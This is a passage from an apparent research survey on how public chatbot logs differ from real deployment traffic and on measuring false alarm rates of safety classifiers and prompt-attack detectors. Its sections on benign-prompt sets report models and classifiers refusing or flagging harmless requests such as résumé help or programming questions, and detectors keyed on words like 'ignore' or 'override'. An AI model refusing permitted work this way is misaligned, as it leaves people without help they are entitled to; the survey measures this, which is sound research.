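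ShareGPT and ShareChat contain chats that people made public after having them. ShareGPT came from a browser extension that let ChatGPT users turn a conversation into a public link. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and retrieved 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT supplied 72% of them and Claude less than 1%, partly because of how often people share from each service and partly because of which pages the archive saved.

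Most of these users presumably didn't know, while chatting, that researchers would read the result. But they could look at the whole conversation before deciding to share it, and Yan and colleagues expect them to have favoured chats that seemed valuable or presentable. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05% in the original WildChat. A modest reluctance to share would be enough to produce such a gap. If 6% of all messages were of the flagged kind, and people were half as likely to publish those as the rest, the published set would contain

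0.06 × 0.5 / (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94) ≈ 3.1%

WildChat's higher figure may be no closer to the truth, because a free service without accounts may attract people who want to write such messages. Yan and colleagues do not claim that either corpus represents the true distribution, and they recommend using the two together.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used both ShareChat and WildChat to measure how often users question or dispute a chatbot's answer when it contains something to check. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, so using one to predict the other would be off by a factor of 1.2. That is reassuringly close for two logs with such different origins. However, this user behaviour is common, and Biswas and Lin included only English conversations from both logs and only users in the United States from WildChat. Their result is weak evidence of how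 closely the logs would agree on a rare model behaviour that depends on a few kinds of prompt.

### WildChat against Bing Copilot

The best way to find out how a public log differs from deployment is to compare it with a company's private records. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. From all conversations in its English-language interface from January to September 2024, they drew about 12,000 users who seemed to be new, deliberately including people with every level of activity, from one day of use to 50 or more. They used a language model to assign each conversation to one of 30 subjects, and did the same for WildChat conversations up to September 2024.

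The table gives the shares of several subjects. Light users were active on at most 10 days and heavy users on at least 26.

| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
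| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat most resembles Copilot's heavy users. On their overall measure of difference between subject mixes, where 0 means identical, WildChat scores 0.19 against heavy users and 0.28 against light ones. But even WildChat's light users asked for creative writing more than three times as often as Copilot's heavy users, and for travel advice half as often, so selecting only Copilot's heavy users would not recreate WildChat's mix of subjects.

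Heavy users of Copilot differed from light users from their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little as they gained experience. The overall mix of requests shifted mainly because new users had different habits. In WildChat, requests to write or edit text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A rate measured on WildChat therefore depends on which months the sample comes from.

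Copilot is a particular product, so we can't tell from this comparison how far WildChat is from ChatGPT or Claude. Some Copilot users typed "facebook" because they wanted to go to Facebook, which makes more sense beside a search box than elsewhere. In WildChat, a "user" is a scrambled internet address. One person may have several addresses and several people may share one, which could blur the difference between light and heavy users. Even without that problem, the subject shares would still be very different.

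### Templates and prolific users

Some of WildChat's messages appear to come from software. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, the largest release, and most of the most common templates appear in bursts after September 2024. The most frequent one, which occurs 200,698 times, describes the model as an AI named Zexy that is chatting with a group of online game players. Others are for extracting names from financial texts or checking whether a text is a job advertisement. People seem to have connected their own programs to the free chatbot.

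These prompts arguably count as organic, since somebody wanted the output, but nobody typed them by hand. They would also be unlikely to reach the ChatGPT website, because developers normally use an API for such work. If the researcher drew 10,000 conversations at random from this release, about 630 would come from the Zexy template. If the Zexy persona claimed a human experience in 10% of its replies, this template would add 0.6 percentage points to her estimate, twice the rate she found on OpenAssistant.

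Hicke and Tomlinson dealt with most of the problem by using only conversations from before September 2024. Directly removing templates made no significant difference to the trends they studied. Removal could still matter when a particular template triggers the behaviour being measured, so researchers would do well to report the behaviour's rate with and without templates.

People can also be repetitive. Gupta and colleagues classified the 573,453 English conversations in the first million-conversation release and found that 34% involved fiction, broadly defined to include roleplay and erotica. Of the users who wrote fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. One person asked for versions of the same time-travel romance, about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, in more than 30 conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share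 of fiction fell to 7.1%.

The two percentages answer different questions. If user u has n(u) conversations, of which a share f(u) involves fiction, and there are U users, then

share of conversations = Σ n(u) · f(u) / Σ n(u)

share for an average user = Σ f(u) / U

Sampling one random conversation from each user estimates the second quantity. Prevalence in deployment corresponds to the first, so 34% is the relevant figure for it and limiting each user to one conversation would be a mistake. But the 34% depends on a small number of prolific storytellers who happened to find this free service, and another product will have different prolific users with different interests. WildChat, unlike OpenAssistant, shows how often people repeat a request, but some of its largest numbers reflect the habits of a few individuals.

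### WildChat against donated histories

Researchers can also ask people for their past chats. European data protection law gives individuals a right to the data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT users can download their histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people on Prolific who requested their files and donated them. About half were in the United States and the rest in four European countries. The researchers paid participants $5 for the conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. The collection, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

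The donated conversations average 6.0 exchanges (a user message and its reply), against 1.7 in WildChat. Part of this gap comes from the entry rules. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, whereas nearly 95% of WildChat's users appear only once. Karnam and colleagues therefore looked for WildChat users who met the same two conditions, found 837 among 2.6 million, and randomly sampled 300. These users had about as many conversations as the donors, but still averaged only 2.6 exchanges in each.

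The same person may well chat differently on the two services. The donated conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from first message to last, compared with 0.4 hours for the matched WildChat users. That average is too long for continuous chatting, so some donors must have returned to old chats, which ChatGPT saves in a sidebar. WildChat's free page, which has no accounts, gives people much less reason to do this. Behaviour that appears only after several exchanges will therefore be harder to find in WildChat, even if its users ask about the right subjects.

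WildChat has many one-time users but is still dominated by heavy ones. If 95% of its users have one conversation each, they account for about 2.5 million of its 4.7 million conversations. The remaining 5% produced the other 2.2 million, or about 17 each. Many of the one-time users may also be people who returned under new internet addresses.

The donors wrote most of these messages before they had heard of the study, so the thought of someone reading them can hardly have affected what they wrote. But people with embarrassing histories were probably less willing to share them for $5, and the downloaded histories presumably lack chats that users had deleted. The study excluded anyone with fewer than 100 conversations, so casual users are missing. Sixty-one per cent of the donors were men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

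The histories also show how users adapted to newer models. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with the most noticeable increase after the release of GPT-4o in 2024. Corpora from 2023 probably contain few replies that simply accept an offer the model has just made. Outside researchers can't use InVivoGPT to fill this gap. To protect the donors, Karnam and colleagues do not share the files and will delete them within three years of finishing the project.

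### The sources side by side

The next table lists the sources from this section. WildChat's size depends on the version. Karnam and colleagues count 4.7 million conversations and Yan and colleagues 3.2 million, probably because the openly available version omits chats that automatic filters flagged as toxic. If so, the filters removed about a third of the conversations from that version.

| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Incentive | Period | Size | Exchanges per conversation | Assistant side | Main exclusion |
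|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworkers, mostly a few dozen regulars | Pay per task or hour | Up to early 2022 | 118,000 comparisons | About 4 | Anthropic models; worker picks the better reply | Repeated everyday requests |
| HH-RLHF, red team | Crowdworkers, including a larger pool | Pay per task or hour | Up to early 2022 | 44,000 comparisons | About 4 | Anthropic models; worker picks the worse reply | Ordinary use |
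| InstructGPT labeller prompts | About 40 contractors | Pay | Up to early 2022 | About 11,000 in the first training stage | 1 | Labellers | Unavailable to outsiders |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Contest prizes | March–April 2023 | 15,011 entries | 1 | Employees | Follow-up messages |
| No Robots | Paid annotators | Pay | 2023 | 10,000 entries | Mostly 1 | Annotators | Most follow-up messages |
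| PRISM | 1,500 Prolific participants | Pay | Late 2023 | 8,011 conversations | About 3 | 21 models | Needs outside the study |
| WildChat-4.8M | Visitors to free chatbots | Free access | 2023 to July 2025 | 4.7 million conversations | 1.7 | OpenAI models | People who refuse publication |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a demo and Chatbot Arena | Free access, comparing models | April–August 2023 | 1 million conversations | 2.0 | 25 models | People with no interest in trying out models |
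| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users with a browser extension | A link to share | Late 2022 to 2023 | 94,145 conversations | 3.5 | ChatGPT | Chats that users kept private |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots | A link to share | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations | 4.6 | Five commercial products | Private chats and links missing from the archive |
| InVivoGPT | 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific | $5 for the conversations | December 2022 to January 2026 | 138,231 conversations | 6.0 | ChatGPT | People with fewer than 100 conversations |

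## How a set of prompts is declared benign and used to count false alarms

A false alarm is a prompt judged harmless that a safety classifier flags or a chatbot refuses. The false alarm rate is simple to calculate once someone has judged the prompts, but people judge them in different ways and by different rules.

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on the rule used to declare prompts benign. For example, a volunteer corpus could easily include a request for a campaign leaflet as an ordinary writing task, but Anthropic's usage policy in 2024 prohibited political campaigning with Claude, its chatbot. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as generating campaign material. If Anthropic's classifier flagged the leaflet request, the flag would be correct under the policy but a false alarm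 under the corpus's label. When outsiders run a company's classifier on a public corpus, part of the false-alarm rate they measure may therefore come from disagreement about what is allowed.

### Where the label comes from

Some corpora count as benign because of the instructions their contributors received. OpenAssistant told contributors not to write requests that the assistant could only refuse, so a researcher can treat the whole corpus as harmless, apart from any such requests the reviewers missed.

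Other prompt sets are considered benign because of their reputation. For *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort requests into harmful, benign and uncertain. Their benign training examples were 3,000 random entries from Dolly and 3,000 quality-filtered English items from OpenAssistant. The Dolly entries count as benign because of their source. This is a reasonable assumption, since employees writing for a company contest have little reason to submit harmful requests.

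The benign and harmful examples may differ in more than harmfulness. Fang and colleagues' 4,950 harmful examples came from a separate collection on subjects such as illegal acts and hate speech. A classifier could separate the two groups fairly well just by learning which subjects are suspicious, and it would then flag a history student's question about a massacre. It is hard to tell whether this happened here, because the benign tests consisted of school mathematics, database queries and MT-Bench, a small set of general questions. A Llama 3 model scored 72.2% on the mathematics with the full SafeThinker system and 72.3% without it, so the system can hardly have refused many of those problems, but they would rarely mention suspicious subjects.

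A judge model can also assign the labels, with or without people checking them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used one for BELLS, a benchmark of systems that detect misuse of chatbots. Its 990 plain prompts are divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. Most of the benign prompts come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dialogues, but so do nearly all the borderline prompts and some of the harmful ones. A prompt's source therefore doesn't show whether it is harmless, so the benign set depends on the labels. GPT-4 assigned the first labels, and people then verified the borderline and harmful prompts. The paper describes this human review in two slightly different ways, so it is less clear whether anyone checked the benign prompts.

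Sometimes a prompt is declared benign because of the response it received. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) measured how often three small open models refused prompts from four benign sets. One set, SafeRLHF-Safe, was supposed to contain ordinary requests. Cao selected its prompts from a larger collection, keeping those whose first recorded response was safe. But a safe response may be a polite refusal of a dangerous request, so this rule can let harmful prompts into the set. The models refused 23.5%, 28.5% and 32.5% of its prompts. For two of the three models, this was the highest rate on any of the four sets, even though the other three contain prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. These results suggest that harmful prompts did get in, so some of the refusals were presumably correct.

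### When the filter resembles the classifier

Running a corpus through a filter seems an easy way to remove harmful prompts. But the filter also removes harmless prompts that it mistakes for harmful ones, and another classifier may well make the same mistakes. Let a be the share of harmless prompts that the tested classifier flags, b the share that the filter removes, and c the share that both flag. After filtering, the measured false alarm rate is

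(a − c) / (1 − b)

Suppose the classifier and the filter each flag 200 of 10,000 harmless prompts, so the classifier's actual false alarm rate is 2%. The researcher removes the prompts the filter flags and tests the classifier on the remaining 9,800. If the two make unrelated mistakes, they flag only about four of the same prompts, so she finds about 196 false alarms and still reports 2%. If they flag 180 of the same prompts, she finds 20 and reports 0.2%. If they are the same model, she finds none, because she has already removed every prompt it flags.

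BELLS has a version of this problem because it tests GPT-4, which also labelled its data. GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of the benign prompts, compared with 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.2% for Grok 2 and 11.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage. They kept a separate evaluation set for GPT-4, but this removes the advantage only if GPT-4 did not label that set too.

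The effect on the ranking could be more than slight. Half of the overall BELLS score depends on the false alarm rate, and GPT-4 came first with 0.926, ahead of Grok 2 with 0.896. Its lower false alarm rate accounts for almost the entire gap:

0.5 × (0.072 − 0.015) ≈ 0.029

However, DeepSeek V3 was not used in the labelling and flagged even fewer benign prompts (0.7%). GPT-4's low rate may therefore be mostly genuine, but the exact share can't be determined from these data.

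A milder form of circularity arises when the same people write a classifier's instructions and choose its test. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) developed a detector for the Singapore government's public-service chatbots. The detector is a general-purpose language model with detailed instructions to treat commands such as creating a chart or formatting a table as legitimate, and the test set includes such commands that resemble attacks. This makes sense for an agency that knows its own users, but the specialised detectors in the comparison never received these instructions, so some of their extra false alarms may reflect a different definition of benign. The model is also instructed to treat a bare request to explain how phishing works as an attack, though a teacher preparing a lesson would surely disagree with that label.

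Too little filtering causes the opposite error. If a share h of a supposedly benign corpus is actually harmful, and the classifier flags a share d of those prompts, the measured false alarm rate is

(1 − h) · a + h · d

If a classifier flags 0.2% of benign prompts and 90% of harmful ones, and one in 200 prompts in the supposedly benign set is actually harmful, its measured false alarm rate will be 0.65%. More than two-thirds of those supposed false alarms would be correct flags. This matters most for good classifiers, because they make so few real mistakes that flagged mislabelled prompts can outnumber them.

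Reading the flagged prompts by hand greatly reduces both problems. If a classifier flags 1% of an unfiltered corpus of 10,000 prompts, only 100 need to be read, and a few undetected harmful prompts among the other 9,900 hardly change the false-alarm rate. The readers should apply a written policy and not know which classifier flagged each prompt. They will still disagree about some prompts, but the researcher can report how many.

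### One classifier, many false alarm rates

Even with perfect labels, the false alarm rate depends heavily on the corpus. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested HERALD, a detector that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They built versions for four models and ran each on seven sets of benign prompts. They report the percentage of prompts that HERALD correctly let through, so the false alarm rate is 100% minus that figure.

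| Benign set | Kind of prompt | False alarm rate, lowest to highest of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 0% |
| Codex | Programming | 0% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.3–0.6% |
| BBH | Reasoning problems | 0.4–0.6% |
| MT-Bench | Mixed general tasks | 0–1.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 2.1–2.9% |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 2.9–6.1% |
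| Average of the seven | | 1.1–1.4% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt report false positives on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, which is true of the average across the sets they included. For the version built on Llama, that average is 1.2%. It would be 0.2% without Alpaca and TruthfulQA, and about 3.8% with only those two. An article could report any of these three figures as the same detector's "false alarm rate on benign prompts".

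Alpaca is probably among the closest of the seven to what people ask a chatbot, since it covers many everyday tasks, so its false-alarm rate of 2.9–6.1% matters more than the zeros. But it is also an imperfect guide to real users, because a language model generated its instructions from a small set of human examples.

The false alarm rate of the ProtectAI detector from the first section varies even more. It flagged around 1% of web pages and emails but far more of agents' harmless tool outputs. Le and colleagues tested what appears to be the same version on 770 benign prompts and 159 attacks. They report a recall (the share of attacks it caught) of 39.6% and a precision (the share of its flags that were correct) of 32.1%. It therefore raised about 196 flags, 63 on attacks and 133 on benign prompts, which is a false alarm rate of 17%. A reported rate of 1% for this detector means little unless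 the report also describes the benign text used to measure it.

The false alarm rate also depends on which prompts count as benign. The benign prompts in BELLS include what to do about a snake bite and whether the chatbot has heard of the word "schadenfreude". Asking how the chatbot feels about abortion, or where to get a free copy of Photoshop, counts as borderline. Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately left flags on borderline prompts out of the false alarm rate to keep disputed cases from affecting the score. But a user who asked about abortion and got blocked would regard that as a false alarm. The published rates cover only prompts that are easy to call harmless, where flags are hardest to justify.

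Then there is the question of what counts as one case. A classifier that checks every user message and wrongly flags 1% of them will interrupt more than 1% of conversations. In a conversation with six user messages, the average number of exchanges in the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

if the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a conversation about one awkward subject can trigger several flags, so the true figure would be lower. A corpus of single opening messages can't show by how much.

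For a chatbot that refuses, the rate also depends on the system prompt (the instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation). Cao gave the three models various roles and personality traits, including pediatrician, software engineer and some that invited rule-breaking. On the benign sets, the average role or trait shifted the refusal rate by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and reversed the decision on 11% to 21% of individual prompts. Anyone reporting a refusal rate on OpenAssistant therefore needs to give the system prompt as well as the name of the corpus.

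### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Le and colleagues argue that the benign examples in common public attack-detection datasets are often greetings or simple factual questions. A detector that only looks for words like "ignore" or "override" raises few false alarms on these examples but flags legitimate instructions that contain those words.

Some researchers therefore collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The sets Cao used include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmless requests with a suspicious framing. Llama 3.2 refused 7% of the first kind and 18.5% of the second, Qwen3.5 refused 8.5% and 33%, and Gemma 4 refused 23% and 24%. Cao used only the first 200 prompts of each set, so small differences mean little, but Qwen3.5 clearly has difficulty with suspicious framing.

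These sets test whether a model can distinguish what a request means from how it looks. They are useful for comparing models and finding particular weaknesses. However, the false-alarm rate depends on how difficult the sets' makers made the prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get refused. A corpus of ordinary benign prompts gives a better estimate if it contains awkward cases about as often as they occur in ordinary use.

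Let t be the share of harmless traffic that looks harmful, a₁ the false alarm rate on that part, and a₀ the rate on everything else. The overall false alarm rate is then

(1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

A hypothetical classifier flags 0.1% of plain benign prompts and 25% of benign prompts that look harmful. If 1% of benign traffic looks harmful, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.35%. If 5% does, the rate is about 1.3%. A researcher with test sets of both kinds can measure the two flag rates (a₀ and a₁), but she needs real traffic to measure the share of benign prompts that look harmful (t).

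A benign set drawn from real traffic can still contain an unrepresentative share of difficult prompts. Le and colleagues picked their 770 benign prompts by hand from the Singapore chatbots' production traffic and deliberately included "False Positive Traps", complex legitimate instructions that resemble attacks. The version of their detector that the government deployed flagged about 30 of the 770, or 3.9%. The researchers chose how many difficult prompts to include, so the false alarm rate in everyday use is probably lower.

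### False alarms in real conversations

Test designers can only include the difficult cases they think of, but others can be found in real conversations. Anthropic's Clio system groups large numbers of Claude conversations by subject so that staff can study how people use the chatbot without reading individual chats. Tamkin and colleagues used it to look for mistakes by the company's safety classifiers on free and Pro accounts.

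Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Across groups of similar conversations, the average rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that the classifiers flagged. To find likely false alarms, they grouped the flagged conversations and looked for groups with low average ratings.

Requests for help with a résumé or job application often triggered the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues suspect this was because résumés contain a lot of personal information, which is also common in attempts to track or target someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security or networking, conversations about choosing a profile picture, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The paper's invented example of these statistics lists a paladin's armour, his hit points and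 the damage done by his flaming greatsword.

Public corpora would probably have missed several of these. OpenAssistant screened for personal data, so a real résumé was unlikely to get through, and volunteers seldom have a job application or notes for tonight's game to paste in. Sets of benign prompts written to look harmful might include the security questions, but someone designing such a set around words like "kill" has no obvious reason to think of résumés. Outside researchers can now write test prompts like these because Anthropic published the list.

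The list can miss false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth when judging the classifiers, so a harmless conversation that Claude rated as concerning and the classifiers flagged would not count as a false alarm. A filter has the same circularity, but here it hides mistakes in real traffic. Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for finding isolated mistakes.

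A list of flagged groups is not enough to calculate a false alarm rate. If many people ask for help with their résumés, these conversations may make up a large share of the false alarms even though the classifier flags only a few per cent of them. Dungeons & Dragons players might be a much smaller group whose conversations it flags half the time. Calculating either group's rate requires counting all its harmless conversations, including those the classifier didn't flag.

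### Why most flags can be wrong

A low false alarm rate does not mean that most flags are correct. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

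90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

About 111 harmless requests get flagged for every harmful one. In general, with h as the share of harmful requests, d as the share of them that the detector catches and a as the false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

h · d / (h · d + (1 − h) · a)

Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more, as the next table shows for the same million requests.

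| False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

An increase in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, roughly the gap between HERALD's average and its result on Alpaca, would add 40,000 false alarms per million requests.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the company blocks flagged requests, the first concern is the 1% of harmless requests that go unanswered. If staff review each flag, they read about 112 conversations to find one harmful request. If a flag only sends the request to a slower, more accurate classifier, 10,000 checks per million requests may be acceptable.

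Precision measured on a test set can be misleadingly high, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic. In Le and colleagues' test, 17% of the prompts were attacks, and 82% of the deployed detector's flags were correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates but only one attack in 10,000 requests, about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure for the Singapore chatbots is probably higher, because the test overrepresented difficult harmless prompts and attacks may be more common there than one in 10,000, but nobody could calculate it from the 82% without knowing how common attacks are.

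Detecting rare harms therefore requires false alarm rates far below 1%, and measuring such rates takes a large corpus. The 330 benign prompts in BELLS, for example, are far too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

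## How far written prompts differ from what users send

Volunteers who imagine what a user might ask, and must avoid typos and repetition, are unlikely to reproduce the mix of requests that a chatbot gets. Researchers measure the difference by comparing the prompts' topics or text embeddings, or by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Each method needs real queries, and researchers outside the chatbot companies mostly have only the public logs. Much of the evidence is therefore about how much these logs differ from ChatGPT's traffic and from each other, and less of it covers written prompts.

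### Measuring the distance

The simplest method sorts both sets of prompts into categories, such as programming or health, and compares the shares. If category k makes up a share P(k) of deployment and Q(k) of the corpus, the total variation distance between the two mixes is

d = ½ · Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The total variation distance between the two category mixes is the smallest share of the corpus that would have to change category for the mixes to match. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

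Embeddings avoid the need for categories. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The average similarity between prompts from two corpora shows roughly how close the corpora are, but it can't be converted directly into an error in a rate.

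Training a classifier makes use of the whole text and still gives a number with a clear meaning. A researcher mixes equal numbers of texts from P and Q, trains a classifier to name the source, and tests it on texts it has not seen. If the two distributions were identical, it could do no better than guessing and would be right half the time. Let A be the set of texts for which it answers "Q". Its accuracy is

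a = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A))

where Q(A) and P(A) are the shares of each distribution that fall in A. Rearranging gives

Q(A) − P(A) = 2a − 1

This difference can't be larger than d, if the sum in d now runs over individual texts instead of categories. Some texts are more common in Q than in P, and their differences add up to a surplus. Both distributions add up to 1, so the texts that are more common in P have an equal surplus in the other direction. Each surplus is half of the total absolute difference, which is d. At best, A contains exactly the texts that are more common in Q, and any other choice leaves out some of the surplus or cancels part of it. Therefore

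d ≥ 2a − 1

A classifier accuracy of 75% means the distance between the corpora is at least 0.5. A better classifier may reveal a larger distance, so failure to tell the corpora apart does not prove that they are alike.

The distance also limits how far a rate can be off. If the chance p(x) of the behaviour lies between p_min and p_max for every prompt, then

|r(P) − r(Q)| ≤ d · (p_max − p_min)

A small distance d therefore guarantees similar rates, but the rates can also be similar when d is large. For example, if every prompt in one corpus ended with a full stop and no prompt in the other did, a classifier could separate them perfectly, even though the model might behave the same way on both. A classifier also only gives a lower bound on d, so it cannot guarantee that the rates are similar.

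### ChatGPT and the public logs by category

OpenAI has published how often each of 23 kinds of request occurs in ChatGPT. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M to find out how common requests for practical instructions are. The table shows some of the categories.

| Kind of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
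|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Editing or critique of the user's text | 10.6% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
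| Questions about the model | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The differences over all 23 categories add up to a distance of 0.32 between each log and ChatGPT. Almost a third of the conversations in either log would have to change category to match ChatGPT's mix, even though real users wrote them. The two logs are somewhat closer to each other, at 0.26. Chang and colleagues attribute the skew to the logs coming from unrestricted public chatbots rather than a finished product.

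Two logs at the same distance from a chatbot's actual traffic can produce different errors, and a single log can overestimate one behaviour while underestimating another. Suppose a chatbot claims a human experience in 3% of its responses to chitchat, role play and questions about itself, and in 0.1% of its other responses. These three kinds of request make up 2.8% of ChatGPT's traffic, 14.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 10.9% of WildChat. The behaviour's rate would then be 0.18% in ChatGPT, 0.51% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.42% in WildChat, so both logs would overestimate it more than twofold. If the 3% applied to health questions instead, the rate would be 0.27% in ChatGPT and 0.13% in WildChat, so WildChat would underestimate it by about half.

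The distance also depends on how finely the categories divide the prompts. Health makes up 5.7% of ChatGPT's traffic and 1.1% of WildChat, while fiction makes up 1.4% and 6.0%. If health and fiction were one category, it would make up 7.1% of each, and these differences would disappear. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so 0.32 is better read as a minimum for the distance between the texts themselves.

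However, some of the 0.32 may come from how the two sides were counted. The ChatGPT figures are from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which drew about 1.1 million conversations from 15 May 2024 to 26 June 2025 and picked one message from each. It reports shares of messages, while Chang and colleagues label all three columns as shares of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues also weighted the sample to keep it in a fixed ratio to the total number of messages sent. It is not entirely clear from their description whether a conversation with 20 messages counts for more than a conversation with two. If it does, subjects that people discuss at length will have larger shares in the ChatGPT column than in a count of conversations.

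The ChatGPT sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business and university plans, so the table is weak evidence of how people use ChatGPT through an employer's account. It also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts, and users who opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or were not logged in.

LMSYS-Chat-1M also covers an earlier period, ending in August 2023, nine months before the ChatGPT sample begins, and what people used ChatGPT for was changing quickly. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, while total daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift away from work came mostly from existing users changing what they used ChatGPT for, rather than from new users with different habits. A log from 2023 could therefore have matched ChatGPT use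 at the time better than the table suggests.

Templates are also a problem in WildChat-4.8M, where the Zexy prompt alone accounts for about 6% of conversations. It seems plausible that the classifier treated these conversations as chitchat, since the Zexy persona chats with game players. If it did, and if Chang and colleagues kept the conversations, Zexy would account for most of the 8.1% in the chitchat row, and removing it would bring WildChat noticeably closer to ChatGPT.

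Deployments other than ChatGPT also matter. Chatterji and colleagues compare their figure of 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with an estimate of 33% among work-related conversations with Claude. They think the gap is partly due to the different users and partly because the Claude figure covers only queries that might concern a job. LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 13.2%, has too much programming to represent ChatGPT but may well have too little to represent Claude.

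### Recognising a corpus from the user's words

Computer vision researchers showed in 2011 that a program could often identify which dataset a photograph came from, although each dataset was meant to represent the visual world in general. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven collections of chatbot conversations. Six contain conversations that users had for their own purposes: two releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of Chatbot Arena conversations from 2025, ShareGPT and ShareChat. The seventh is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues with crowdworkers.

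To keep the classifier from relying on giveaways, Suh and Chang kept only English conversations and removed duplicates, common templates, and the markers that some collections use to hide names and other personal data. These markers occur in half of ShareChat's conversations. They replaced every assistant response with the same placeholder, so the classifier saw only the user's messages and the number of turns. They drew 50,000 conversations from each collection and used 40,000 for training, 3,000 for choosing settings and 7,000 for the test.

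Suh and Chang's classifier used an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn each conversation into a vector. They trained only a final layer, which predicts the conversation's source collection from this vector. The classifier was correct 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

They also tested many of the collections in pairs, so we can apply the 2a − 1 bound. The results are in the last column of the table.

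| Pair | Accuracy | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M and WildChat-4.8M | 62.8% | 0.26 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena 2025 | 77.4% | 0.55 |
| WildChat-1M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 0.57 |
| WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 85.1% | 0.70 |
| ShareGPT and ShareChat | 86.8% | 0.74 |
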